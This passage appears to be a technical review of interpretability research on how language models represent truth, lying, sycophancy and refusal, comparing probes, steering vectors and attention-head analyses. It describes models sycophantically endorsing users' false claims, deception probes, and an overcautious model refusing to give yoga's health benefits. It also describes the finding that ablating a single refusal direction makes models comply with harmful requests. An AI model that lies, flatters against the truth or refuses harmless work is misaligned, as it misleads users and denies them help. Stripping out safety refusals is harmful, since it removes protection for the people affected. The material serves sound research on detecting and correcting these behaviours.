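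The probe trained on all domains succeeded on all of them, so at least one direction separates true from false examples in every domain tested. But the probe's training data included examples from each of those domains. Suppose seven domains each have their own truth direction, perpendicular to the others. Each example scores +1 if true or −1 if false along its own domain's direction, and 0 along the other six. Every true example then scores +1 along the sum of the seven directions, and every false one scores −1. But if an eighth domain has its own direction, perpendicular to the first seven, all its examples score 0 along that sum. A probe can therefore classify examples perfectly in every domain it was trained on and still fail completely in a new one.

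The results of Azizian and colleagues look partly like this. Their probes did much worse when the researchers left the target task out of training. A probe trained on all seven tasks did about as well as one made by adding the weights of the seven separate probes, and both did only slightly worse than the task-specific probes.

A larger experiment found more generality. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, collected 49 datasets covering 17 tasks, and kept three tasks (eight datasets) for testing. These are the average accuracies of their logistic-regression probes on LLaMA2-7B-chat:

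| Training data | Accuracy on the eight test datasets |
|---|---|
| TruthfulQA only | 54% |
| 41 datasets from the 14 other tasks | 69% |
| The same, plus other datasets from the task being tested | 71% |
| All datasets, including the one being tested | 79% |

Guessing gives about 50% accuracy, and asking the model directly whether an answer was correct gave 65%. A probe trained on many tasks therefore worked on unfamiliar ones, though only a little better than asking the model. Adding the target dataset to the training data helped by widely varying amounts, raising accuracy from 71% to 75% on TriviaQA but from 66% to 90% on XSum, a set of news summaries. Training on ten examples per dataset worked about as well as training on 800, whereas adding more tasks generally helped.

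But not every kind of variety helps. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found that the subject and structure of the training facts explained only 2.5% of the variation in how well deception probes performed. In *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), combining fabrications, exaggerations and omissions in the training data didn't automatically make lies easier to detect, and may have made the signal less clear. Ying and colleagues recommend training detectors on data as diverse as possible, but warn that the detectors may still miss a new kind of deception.

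It is also unclear what the joint probe detects. It may track whether the model is being honest given what the user asked for, or it may combine several narrower signals, as in the example of the seven domains. It can't be detecting literal truth, because a true statement counts as honest in most of the domains but as a lie in the expectation-inverted one.

### Comparing probes by the scores they give

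Researchers often infer that two tasks have separate truth signals when their truth directions have a low cosine similarity. For example, *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) compared the directions that mark correct answers on three sets of questions in five models. No pair had a cosine above 0.31, and most cosines had an absolute value below 0.17. The paper describes the directions as occupying nearly independent subspaces.

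Ordinary cosine similarity gives every dimension of the activations equal weight, even though activations vary far more in some dimensions than in others. The data that Ying and colleagues used had an effective dimensionality below 100, in a space of 8,192 dimensions. Two probes can differ in thousands of dimensions where the activations hardly vary, with almost no effect on their scores. The researchers therefore used Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which weights the comparison by the variation in the test data:

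cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) × √(bᵀΣb))

Here a and b are the weights of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which describes how much each entry varies and how each pair of entries varies together.

The vectors a = (1, 1) and b = (1, −1) have an ordinary cosine of 0, because 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. Suppose the two entries vary independently in the test data, with a variance of 9 for the first and 0.01 for the second.

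- aᵀΣb = 9 − 0.01 = 8.99
- aᵀΣa = bᵀΣb = 9 + 0.01 = 9.01
- cos_Σ(a, b) = 8.99 / 9.01 ≈ 0.998

The probes are perpendicular, yet they rank the test examples almost identically, because they disagree only about an entry that barely changes.

If the data are centered (the average activation has been subtracted from each example), the Mahalanobis cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the same test examples. This is because aᵀΣb is the covariance of the scores, and aᵀΣa and bᵀΣb are their variances.

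For each pair of domains, Ying's team used test data from the second domain to compute this correlation between a probe trained on the first and a probe trained on the second. It accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. The definitional and empirical probes had an ordinary cosine near zero, even though one transferred to the other's domain with an AUROC of 0.99. Ying and colleagues think this flaw in ordinary cosine similarity also explains why Azizian's team found only a moderate correlation between cosine and transfer. The better measure doesn't change the transfer scores, so the probes that failed in Azizian's experiments still failed.

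A follow-up by three of the same researchers explains why the fit is so close. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, start from a number s, the gap between a probe's average scores for true and false examples divided by the spread of its scores within each group. If the two groups are equally large and their scores follow bell curves, then

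AUROC = Φ(s/√2),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. If the target's own probe also separates the groups very well, the Mahalanobis cosine is close to s/√(4 + s²). The two formulas give curves of similar shape, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line:

| s | Mahalanobis cosine | AUROC | Straight line, 0.5 + 0.564 × cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
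| −1 | −0.45 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

By these formulas, an AUROC of 0.55 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.09, and an AUROC of 0.28 to a cosine of about −0.38. The relation held in three models and on 24 datasets, including some on sentiment and author gender, with an R² above 0.93 in every condition. With ordinary cosine similarity, R² was as low as 0.06. The fit was looser, with an R² of 0.79, when the researchers used the difference between class averages as the target's probe.

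The R² of 0.98 is less impressive as a forecast than it first appears, because the formula requires a probe already trained on labeled examples from the target domain. Anyone who has those examples can run the old probe on them and measure its AUROC. The Mahalanobis cosine is more useful for explaining why a probe transferred, and for showing that a low ordinary cosine is poor evidence of separate truth signals.

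### Erasing the shared part to see what remains

Joint training finds directions that work everywhere, but it can't show whether the model also has directions that work in only one domain. To look for those, Ying and colleagues removed the shared directions and trained new probes on what was left. They call the procedure Stratified INLP, after an older method called iterative nullspace projection. It works as follows:

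1. Train a probe on all domains together and scale its weights to length 1. Call the result v.
2. Remove v from every activation h by replacing h with h − (v·h)v. The new activations all have a reading of 0 along v.
3. Train another probe on the new activations and remove its direction too. Repeat until there are five general directions, all perpendicular to one another.
4. Do the same for groups of related domains, such as definitional, empirical and fictional truth, to remove what only those domains share.
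5. Train probes on each domain separately, using what remains.

The first general direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on insider trading, and the next four also did well across domains. After all the shared directions were removed, probes trained on a single domain were still accurate in that domain but mostly close to chance in others.

So the model has several general directions, and after one is removed, a probe can still detect truth using the others. An intervention that targets only one could miss the rest. The narrow directions are harder to interpret. Step 4 removes most of what could have transferred, so their failure on other domains is partly a result of the method. It is more informative that any signal remained, but that signal may not be truth. Gemini may, for example, write false definitions in a characteristic way that differs from how it writes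 false claims about fiction. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that statements written by a model may contain such patterns.

They used LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) to find truth directions that work on some domains but not all. LEACE changes the activations as little as possible while ensuring that no linear probe can recover a chosen label. The researchers erased the label "true or false" for one kind of truth, trained new probes on the other domains and tested each probe on every domain. The new probes were still nearly perfect on their own domains but fell to chance on the erased one. They transferred well to some of the remaining domains and failed on others, depending on which kind of truth had been erased and which domain the probe was trained on.

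Directions shared by some domains but not all would produce this pattern. Suppose a probe for definitional truth reaches an AUROC of 0.9 on logical truth, which is 0.4 above chance. Directions that both domains share with ethical truth contribute 0.3 of this, and directions that only the two of them share contribute 0.1. Erasing ethical truth removes the 0.3, so the probe's AUROC on logical truth falls to 0.6. When Ying's team fitted a model of this kind to all their transfer and erasure results, most of the weight went to directions shared by three to six domains. The model is rough, since contributions to AUROC don't add up this way when scores are near 1. Still, the selective failures are hard to explain with only one universal direction and one direction specific to each domain.

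Neither erasure experiment measured whether the model's answers changed, so they don't show which of these directions the model uses.

### What changes when a base model becomes an assistant

Ying and colleagues then asked whether sycophantic lying had been this separate from other falsehoods before post-training. They compared assistant models with their base versions, which had learned only to predict text. Probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth were tested on sycophantic lies:

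| Model | Base version | Assistant version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Llama 8B | 0.74 | 0.59 |

The smallest Llama model, with 3 billion parameters, showed the same pattern, and the directions were also more similar in the base versions. In two pairs of Qwen models, however, the difference appeared only when the researchers penalized large probe weights more strongly, so part of the effect may depend on how they trained the probes.

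Even in the base models, 0.74 is too low for reliable detection. After post-training, a detector built from factual statements was worse at catching sycophantic lies, but a probe trained on such lies could still detect them, so the assistants had not lost the information. Ying and colleagues suggest that this shift may help explain why assistants are more sycophantic than base models. The comparison can't establish that, because post-training changes many other things at once, and some researchers trace sycophancy to a mechanism it shares with lying.

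### Directions that detect and directions that steer

Ying's team ran a steering test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to find out whether the model uses these directions. They took 1,024 factual questions from SimpleQA Verified and paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. For each question, they measured log P(correct) − log P(wrong) with and without a truth direction added at layer 15.

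On average, the domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small. If the model originally gave the correct answer three times the probability of the wrong one, a change of +0.05 would raise that ratio to about 3.15, and −0.07 would lower it to about 2.80. The effects were largest on questions where the model already strongly favored the correct answer (about +0.10 and −0.11) and minimal where it favored the wrong one. The domain-specific directions mainly made wrong answers less probable. The general direction made both answers more probable, but it increased the wrong answer's probability more.

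The result favors narrow directions, but the test suited them because SimpleQA is purely factual and many of these directions came from factual datasets. The general direction came from data that also included sycophancy, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm. These results come from one small model, one benchmark and one steering strength, so they don't show how a general direction would perform on ethical questions or flattery, for example.

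The test also used directions found by probes, which are often poor for steering. In Marks and Tegmark's Spanish-word experiment, the difference between average activations moved the model's judgments much more than a logistic-regression probe of similar accuracy. Another invented example shows why. Let the first entry of each activation be t + n, where t is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones and n is unrelated noise, and let the second entry be n alone. The best probe is (1, −1), because subtracting the second entry from the first cancels the noise and leaves exactly t. But the average true and false activations differ only in the first entry, so the direction from false to true is (1, 0). Steering along the probe's direction would also lower the second entry, which wastes part of the push on something unrelated to truth and may disturb other behavior.

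Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between these two extremes:

w = (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ, scaled to length 1

Δμ is the difference between the class averages, Σ_W is the covariance within the classes, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction that cancels noise, like the probe in the example, and a very large λ gives the mean difference. The researchers compared the directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount, so that no direction would do better just because it was applied more strongly.

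They did this in three models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, for truthfulness and for positive or negative sentiment. The best detectors had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. The best directions for steering always lay closer to the mean difference. On truthfulness, the best detector changed the models' preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference did. On sentiment, the best detector steered about as well as the mean difference, so the steering gap depends on the concept.

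Choosing a better direction may not be enough either. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven methods, including probe weights, the mean difference and small trained add-ons, on models that reuse the same layers several times. None consistently increased the number of correct answers on new questions, although the tests were small. A direction can mark an answer as probably wrong without containing the right answer. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports a similar gap between detecting deception and controlling it.

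This gap alone can't explain why the narrow directions beat the general one in the test by Ying and colleagues, since both kinds came from probes. The researchers offer two other explanations, which have different consequences for anyone trying to fix a model.

One possible explanation is that the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy, which made it a poor match for a factual benchmark. In that case, a general fix might still be possible, but developers would have to test it in every domain it is meant to cover, because steering that reduces flattery could also make factual answers slightly worse. They might do better with a direction shared by a few related domains, such as one of those found using LEACE.

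The other explanation is that the general direction is only a sum of narrow ones, as in the example of the seven domains, and that the model's answers depend on the narrow ones. A single probe could then monitor many domains if its training data covered them, but developers would have no common mechanism to repair and would need a separate fix for each group of domains. Correcting factual errors would not change sycophancy unless the two shared a narrower direction. Researchers could help decide between the two explanations by steering with the general direction on sycophantic and ethical questions as well as factual ones, using mean differences instead of probe weights.

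## Do lying and agreeing with the user use the same mechanism?

When a model agrees with a user who says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it may have missed the error, or it may have represented the claim as false and agreed anyway, which would make its sycophancy a kind of lying. If lying and sycophancy use the same mechanism, correcting one should also reduce the other. Ying and colleagues' results gave little reason to expect this, because their probes trained on plain factual statements did barely better than chance at detecting sycophantic lies. Two months later, a study of attention heads reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

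### Heads that respond to false claims

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) compares two tasks in twelve open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. In the sycophancy prompts, a user proposes an answer to a trivia question and asks "Am I correct?" In the prompts Pandey labels "factual lying", the model has to say whether a statement is true or false. The label is misleading, because nothing in these prompts instructs the model to lie or gives it a reason to.

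Pandey scored every attention head on each task separately:

1. Take 200 prompts with a wrong claim and average what the head adds to the model's running total at the end of the prompt.
2. Do the same for 200 prompts with the same wording and a correct claim.
3. Subtract one average from the other. The head's score is the length of the resulting vector.

For a model with N heads, Pandey then listed the √N highest-scoring heads on each task. Two random lists of that length would share about one head, because √N × √N / N = 1. Pandey's lists shared between 40% and 87% of their heads, with a median of 67%.

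| Model | Heads on each list | Heads on both lists | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 15 | 13 | 87% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72 | 57 | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 | 48 | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 21 | 66% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 40 | 16 | 40% |

The two tasks used different trivia questions, so the heads can't simply be responding to particular facts. Pandey repeated the comparison on a second dataset, Natural Questions, and again found 13 of 15 heads in common in Gemma-2-2B and 47 of 72 in Llama-3.3-70B. When the second task no longer involved judging correctness, the overlap in Gemma-2-2B fell to 5 of 15.

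The score measures the length of a head's response but not its direction. If a false claim makes a head add (3, 0) in one task and (0, 3) in the other, the head scores 3 both times, although the two additions are perpendicular. Across the six models Pandey checked, the top 20 heads' average cosine between tasks ranged from 0.43 to 0.81. In five of the six, at least one head had a negative cosine.

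A high score also doesn't show that a head affects the answer, so Pandey ranked the heads in three smaller models by patching instead. The top-15 lists shared 10 heads in Gemma-2-2B and 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B.

A third set of prompts told the model to be dishonest and assert a wrong answer. This is much closer to ordinary lying, and the overlap with sycophancy varied more across models, from 25% in Phi-4 to 74% in Qwen3-8B. The honest and dishonest prompts here were worded differently, so some of the heads may respond to the instruction itself.

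### Changing the shared heads

Pandey's best evidence for a common mechanism comes from path patching, which patches one connection between parts of the network at a time. In Gemma-2-2B, the effects of 275 connections on one task had a correlation of 0.993 with their effects on the other. The correlations in Phi-4 were between 0.988 and 0.995. Such close agreement would be unlikely unless each model used many of the same connections to process a false claim in both tasks.

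Switching the heads off in Gemma-2-2B, however, raised sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81% but barely changed accuracy on true-or-false questions, which went from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that the heads control deference, not knowledge. If the true-or-false answers had also depended on these heads, accuracy should have fallen. Even if other parts of the network compensated, only one of the two behaviors changed.

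The effects also differed between models. Switching off the shared heads in Qwen3-8B *lowered* sycophancy by 61 percentage points. Accuracy stayed at 50%, which is no better than guessing, so it had little room to fall. In Llama-3.1-70B, Pandey replaced the shared heads' outputs with their averages, which changed sycophancy no more than doing the same to randomly chosen heads.

Removing directions came closer to changing both behaviors. In Mistral-7B, removing the direction for true versus false statements cut sycophancy by 14%, but removing the sycophancy direction slightly strengthened the model's response to false statements. After Pandey trained the model to be less sycophantic, removing either direction weakened the other behavior, with reductions of 22% and 18%. The reductions were larger in a similarly trained Gemma-2-2B (42% and 54%), but there was no matching test of that model before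 training. The two behaviors therefore affect each other in some models, but too weakly and irregularly for a developer to count on fixing both at once.

### Why had probes found so little overlap?

Part of Pandey's explanation for the earlier results is that ordinary probes also fit task-specific variation, whereas the difference between average activations keeps mainly what the tasks share. In Pandey's data, the probe weights for the two tasks had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, while the differences in average activations had similarities of 0.44 to 0.73.

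That may explain why the probes' weights looked unrelated, but it doesn't explain why Ying's probes failed on sycophantic lies. Pandey's own sycophancy probes scored 0.83 to 0.85 on false statements in three models and 0.61 in a fourth. According to the paper's technical appendix, these probes were logistic regressions on the full activations, the same kind that Pandey blames for the earlier failures.

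A difference in the examples seems more likely to matter. Pandey trained a probe to detect whether the user's claim is wrong, using activations from before the model answers. Ying's sycophantic lies are answers in which the model has already given in to the user. Both teams studied Llama-3.3-70B, which gave in on 3.5% of Pandey's prompts. Pandey's list of "sycophancy" heads for this model therefore comes almost entirely from conversations in which the model was about to correct the user.

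Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, tested sycophancy in longer conversations. After the model answered a question correctly, the user replied, "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" They trained a probe on each attention head to predict whether the model would abandon its answer, then compared these probes with ones from earlier research that identified truthful answers. In Gemma-3-4B, the two sets of probes shared only 32% of their top 32 heads, and the average cosine between them was −0.22.

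The negative cosine is consistent with a shared mechanism. One direction points toward giving in and the other toward the truth, so a weak common component would make the cosine negative. The steering results are harder to reconcile with a single mechanism. Steering toward truth improved accuracy but left the rate of giving in unchanged, while steering away from sycophancy lowered that rate with little effect on accuracy.

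Pandey attributes the limited overlap to differences in prompt format and says that using identical templates for both tasks avoids the problem. But the paper's templates differ between tasks, and the wording stays the same only between the true and false versions within each task. This is a sensible control because it prevents a head from scoring highly just by responding to a change in wording.

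The two templates are still similar because both present one trivia claim and ask for a verdict on it, which makes the sycophancy prompt close to a fact-checking exercise. In ordinary use, people often pressure the model after it has answered, without asking it to check anything. Lying and sycophancy may therefore share fewer heads in those conversations, where sycophancy does the most harm, than they do in Pandey's setup.

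### How the user's opinion enters

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, raise a more basic objection. Because Pandey found the heads by contrasting correct opinions with incorrect ones, they argue, the heads probably reflect whether a claim is true, not what the user thinks. Their own experiment separated the two. They gave models multiple-choice science questions in three versions:

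- the question alone, which the model answers correctly
- the same question with a user who believes a wrong answer
- the question alone, with the letters of the right answer and a wrong one swapped

The model's chosen letter changes in both the second and third versions, but only the second contains an opinion. Chen and colleagues patched activations from the first version into each of the others. Heads that mattered in both cases retrieve the answer, whatever it is, while those that mattered only in the second must be related to the opinion.

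In Llama-3.1-8B, the user's opinion began to affect the last position in the prompt around layer 12, and the answer appeared there only from layer 17. Switching off a small set of the earlier "opinion heads" removed most of the sycophancy and barely reduced accuracy on questions that didn't include an opinion. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the opinion signal was spread over more heads.

These results and Pandey's can both be right. To agree knowingly with a false claim, a model must represent both that the claim is false and what the user believes. Lying might use only the first of these representations. If so, blocking the opinion heads would reduce sycophancy without affecting lying, though Chen and colleagues did not test lying.

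They did test whether different kinds of pressure use the same heads, which is relevant to Pandey's point about format. Eight of the top ten opinion heads stayed the same when the questions had no answer choices. Eight also stayed the same when the user stated the opinion in a second turn, and when the user described the answer without naming it, for example calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element". But when the user only asked "Are you sure?", the overlap fell to four of ten, and the correlation between the heads' effects fell to 0.27. Several of the heads specific to this kind of pushback encoded the model's original answer, apparently to suppress it.

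Leaving out the user's preferred answer therefore made a large difference, while moving the disagreement to a later turn made little. Genadi's team also had the user express doubt without suggesting another answer. The low overlap they found with truthfulness may be due less to a distracting format than to this form of sycophancy working differently.

### Agreement about facts and opinions

A model can also give in to a user on a question that has no right answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. In Pandey's experiments, this kind of agreement involved many of the same attention heads as judging facts. But the heads wrote in almost perpendicular directions for the two tasks (absolute cosines below 0.14), and switching them off had small effects that differed in sign between models.

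Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) compared the two kinds of giving in more directly in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*. The assistant first corrects a false claim in their factual conversations and takes a neutral position in their opinion conversations. The user then pushes back, and the assistant either holds its ground or concedes. The researchers trained a separate probe on each kind of conversation to distinguish these outcomes, then tested each probe on both kinds.

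| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC in Gemma-3-12B | AUROC in Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual sycophancy | Factual | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Factual sycophancy | Opinion | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinion sycophancy | Opinion | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinion sycophancy | Factual | 0.87 | 0.70 |

When tested on the other kind of conversation, the probes scored 0.07 and 0.06 lower in Gemma, but 0.30 and 0.22 lower in Llama. The small drop in Gemma could partly reflect wording shared by both kinds of conversation. The researchers took the activations after the assistant had finished conceding or refusing to concede, so a probe might pick up phrases typical of a concession.

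Steering partly guards against that possibility, and it produced the same contrast between Gemma and Llama. In Gemma, the steering vectors for factual and opinion sycophancy had a cosine similarity of 0.84, and either vector changed the rate of either kind by 63 to 82 percentage points. In Llama, the cosine similarity was −0.11. Steering with the matching vector changed the factual rate by 22 points and the opinion rate by 59, while the other vector changed them by only 11 and 19.

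Whether a fix for one kind of sycophancy also works on the other seems to depend on the model. The study tested only one model from each family, and the models differed in size, so it can't show what causes the difference. Baez and colleagues also warn that their examples may contain patterns unrelated to sycophancy, which might explain why steering had only a weak effect on factual sycophancy in Llama.

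They then tried to reduce both factual and opinion sycophancy in Llama. A single vector made from all the examples lowered factual sycophancy to 11% and opinion sycophancy to 14%, while separate vectors, each with its own strength, lowered them to 9% and 7%. Some improvement was likely anyway, because a search over two strengths covers many more combinations than a search over one, probably including something close to the single vector. Still, halving the opinion rate is useful for a method that needs only one extra vector.

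### Agreement, praise and telling the truth

Flattery seems less closely related to lying than agreement is. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) separated three behaviors: agreeing with a wrong claim, agreeing with a correct claim and praising the user. In one example, the user believes that 18 − 12 = 5, though the models could do the subtraction when nobody suggested an answer.

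In Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement had a cosine of about 0.99 in the early layers, which fell to about 0.07 by layer 25. The praise direction's cosine with each of them stayed below 0.2 in all layers. Steering toward agreement with wrong claims changed the rate of such agreement by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers, while the largest effect on the other two behaviors averaged 1.0 point. Steering was less selective for praise in Llama-3.1-8B, where a 38.8-point change in praise came with a 7.9-point effect on the other behaviors.

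A developer could therefore stop a model from endorsing errors without reducing its flattery. Tests on factual questions might miss the remaining flattery, because excessive praise is much more common in social and interpretive settings than in objective reasoning (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026, *Sycophantic Praise*).

A badly chosen fix can also reduce appropriate agreement. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, asked Llama-3-8B whether it agreed with each of two opposite opinions, such as "cats are better than dogs" and the reverse. If it usually agreed with both, Buchan counted the topic as sycophantic. Steering along the average difference between disagreement and agreement cut the model's agreement on those topics by 89%, but it also cut agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14%. The two kinds of agreement occupied largely separate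 regions of the activation space, but Buchan's steering direction came from examples that mixed them and affected both. Vennemeyer's team built a separate direction for each kind and saw much less of this side effect.

Distinguishing between motives for agreeing may have less practical value. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) gave Gemma-2 personas that agree with the user out of warmth, a wish for approval or fear of conflict. Probes distinguished the three kinds of agreement perfectly from layer 14 onward, but all three contained the same dominant direction and used mostly the same attention heads. Removing the directions specific to each kind had little effect on the output, so the results are better evidence that probes can detect the differences than that the model depends on them.

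### Training one behavior and testing the other

The most direct test would be to train a model to be less sycophantic and then check whether it lies less. Pandey did the first part with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more probable relative to the other. This cut sycophancy from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. Afterward, sycophancy probes detected false statements almost as well as before, with AUROC falling from 0.844 to 0.836 in Mistral and from 0.674 to 0.648 in Gemma.

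Pandey did not report whether the models became less willing to lie. The stable probe scores suggest that training mostly changed how the models responded to the error signal, not the signal itself. Similarly, when Meta updated Llama-3.1-70B to Llama-3.3-70B, sycophancy fell from 39% to 3.5%, but the number of shared heads fell only from 57 to 51 out of 72. There is no obvious reason why a fix that acts after the shared part of the computation would carry over to lying.

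Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, ran the experiment in the other direction by fine-tuning models from the GPT-OSS and Qwen families to be more sycophantic. They then measured accuracy on TruthfulQA, compliance with harmful requests, willingness to lie about facts, and answers to open-ended questions about values. Every measure of misbehavior rose by less than 5 percentage points.

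Although misbehavior increased only slightly, the fine-tuning did affect the models. Three of the four became significantly better at telling prompts written in the style of AI researchers from ordinary ones. But the training examples dealt with opinions on politics and language-processing research, where a model can agree with the user without saying anything false. The experiment is good evidence that training a model to agree with users does not automatically make it lie. It is weaker evidence about models trained to endorse factual errors, especially if they separate facts from opinions as Llama does in Baez's study.

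Training that favors correcting a user's mistakes can also fail to prevent sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) traced sycophancy through the training of OLMo-3-7B, a model whose training data and intermediate versions are public. During the direct preference optimization (DPO) stage, the share of correct answers that the model abandoned under pressure rose from 12% to 32%. The data contained no clear examples of this behavior, and when exactly one response in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that response was preferred only 10.6% of the time.

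The increase came mainly from pairs in which a large, sycophantic model wrote every preferred response and a small, much less sycophantic model wrote every rejected one. Training on those pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, and swapping the preferred and rejected responses lowered it to 0.6%. Few responses in the data endorsed the user's view, so the preference for correcting false premises may have been too rare to have much effect. Even so, developers who screened these pairs for honesty would have found little wrong with them and would still have trained a more sycophantic model.

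## Is declining for lack of knowledge the same as declining for safety?

A model may reply "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" because it lacks the knowledge to answer (knowledge-based refusal) or because an answer would be harmful or against policy (safety-based refusal). If both kinds of refusal use the same mechanism, training a model to refuse harmful requests might also make it more willing to admit when it doesn't know something. It might just as easily make the model decline questions it could have answered.

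In 2024, refusal looked like an unusually simple case of a shared intent. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found in each one a single direction on which refusal largely depended. Removing it made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to give the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

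Arditi and his co-authors found the direction by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, so they couldn't tell whether models also use it when declining for other reasons. They also tested only written replies, not tool use. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues later found that several independent directions can control refusal in the same model (*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, 2025).

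### Four versions of one question

Trivia questions and harmful requests differ in topic and wording, which makes the two kinds of refusal hard to compare. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, therefore built 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In their worked example, every prompt asks how to find a phone number, and only the target changes:

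| Kind of refusal | The model should decline | The model should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-based | Zane Carter, a character in a novel | The Library of Congress |
| Safety-based | Sarah Johnson, who lives in the user's building | The building's management office |

They tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, plus a copy of each that they had trained further on both kinds of refusal. They kept a set only if all six models declined and answered as intended.

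At each layer, they computed a direction for each kind of refusal. They took the activation at the end of each declined prompt, subtracted the activation at the end of its answerable counterpart, and averaged the differences over the 213 sets. The cosine similarity between the two directions peaked between a quarter and half of the way through the network, at 0.70 to 0.79 depending on the model.

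Subtracting the counterpart cancels most of the effect of shared wording, but not a difference that both pairs share. In the example, both prompts the model should decline name an individual and both counterparts name an institution, so part of the common direction could represent that contrast. To check whether shared templates explained the similarity, the researchers also compared the activations before subtraction. The two answerable prompts were more alike than the two the model should decline (0.94 and 0.90 in the original Llama). They say this rules out the templates, but shared templates would be expected to produce the same result.

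Son and colleagues then split each direction into a common part, with a length of 0.92 to 0.95, and a remainder of 0.32 to 0.39. These numbers add no evidence, because they defined the common direction as the bisector, which lies exactly halfway between the two. For two directions of length 1 with cosine c, simple geometry gives:

common part = √((1 + c)/2)

remainder = √((1 − c)/2)

A cosine of 0.70 gives a common part of 0.92 and a remainder of 0.39, and a cosine of 0.79 gives 0.95 and 0.32. Even two perpendicular directions would each have a common part of 0.71. As a separate check, the researchers trained one probe on both kinds of refusal together, and it distinguished refusals from answerable prompts well. But a probe trained that way can succeed by adding two unrelated signals, as the earlier example of seven truth domains showed.

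### A probe that transfers better one way than the other

They also trained a probe on each kind of refusal and tested it on both.

| Probe trained on | Accuracy on knowledge-based refusal | Accuracy on safety-based refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-based refusal | 95–96% | 58–63% |
| Safety-based refusal | 80–86% | 82–86% |

The safety probe works about as well on knowledge-based refusal as on safety-based refusal, while the knowledge probe does little better than chance on safety-based refusal. The same asymmetry appeared in the original models, in two newer models and on a second set of 125 matched examples, so the extra refusal training did not create it.

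Son and colleagues infer that safety-based refusal relies more on the shared component, while knowledge-based refusal has more mechanisms of its own. Part of the gap in transfer may instead arise because the knowledge prompts are easier to tell from their counterparts. Suppose the scores follow bell curves with the same spread in every direction, the two directions have a cosine of 0.75, and the knowledge probe scores 96% on its own task while the safety probe scores 82% on its own. The safety probe would then score about 90% on knowledge, and the knowledge probe about 75% on safety, even though the overlap is symmetric. That gap is 15 points, compared with the 22 to 27 they found. A badly placed cutoff could also lower the knowledge probe's accuracy on the safety prompts without affecting how well it ranks them.

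If their interpretation is right, training on safety-based refusal might affect knowledge-based refusal more than the reverse. The probes can't establish this because they only read activations.

### When the reason for refusing appears

Son and colleagues propose that a model's refusal is determined before the reason for it. To test this, they took the last-layer remainder specific to knowledge-based refusal and measured how far each kind of refusal lay along it in earlier layers. Both measurements stayed near zero through most of the network, then moved apart in the final layers. The split in the last layer is guaranteed, because the remainders on either side of a bisector always point in opposite directions. Its late appearance is more informative, and the pattern held when they took the remainder from other layers.

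They also translated the final-layer directions into words. The common direction favored "sorry" and "regret" over "yes" and "sure". The difference between the two directions linked knowledge-based refusal to words such as "presently", and safety-based refusal to "illegal" and "privacy". However, a model settles on its next word in its final layers, so this difference may reflect how it phrases the reason for refusing rather than how it finds that reason. It must have registered earlier that Zane Carter is fictional or that Sarah Johnson is a private person, because otherwise it would have had no grounds to refuse.

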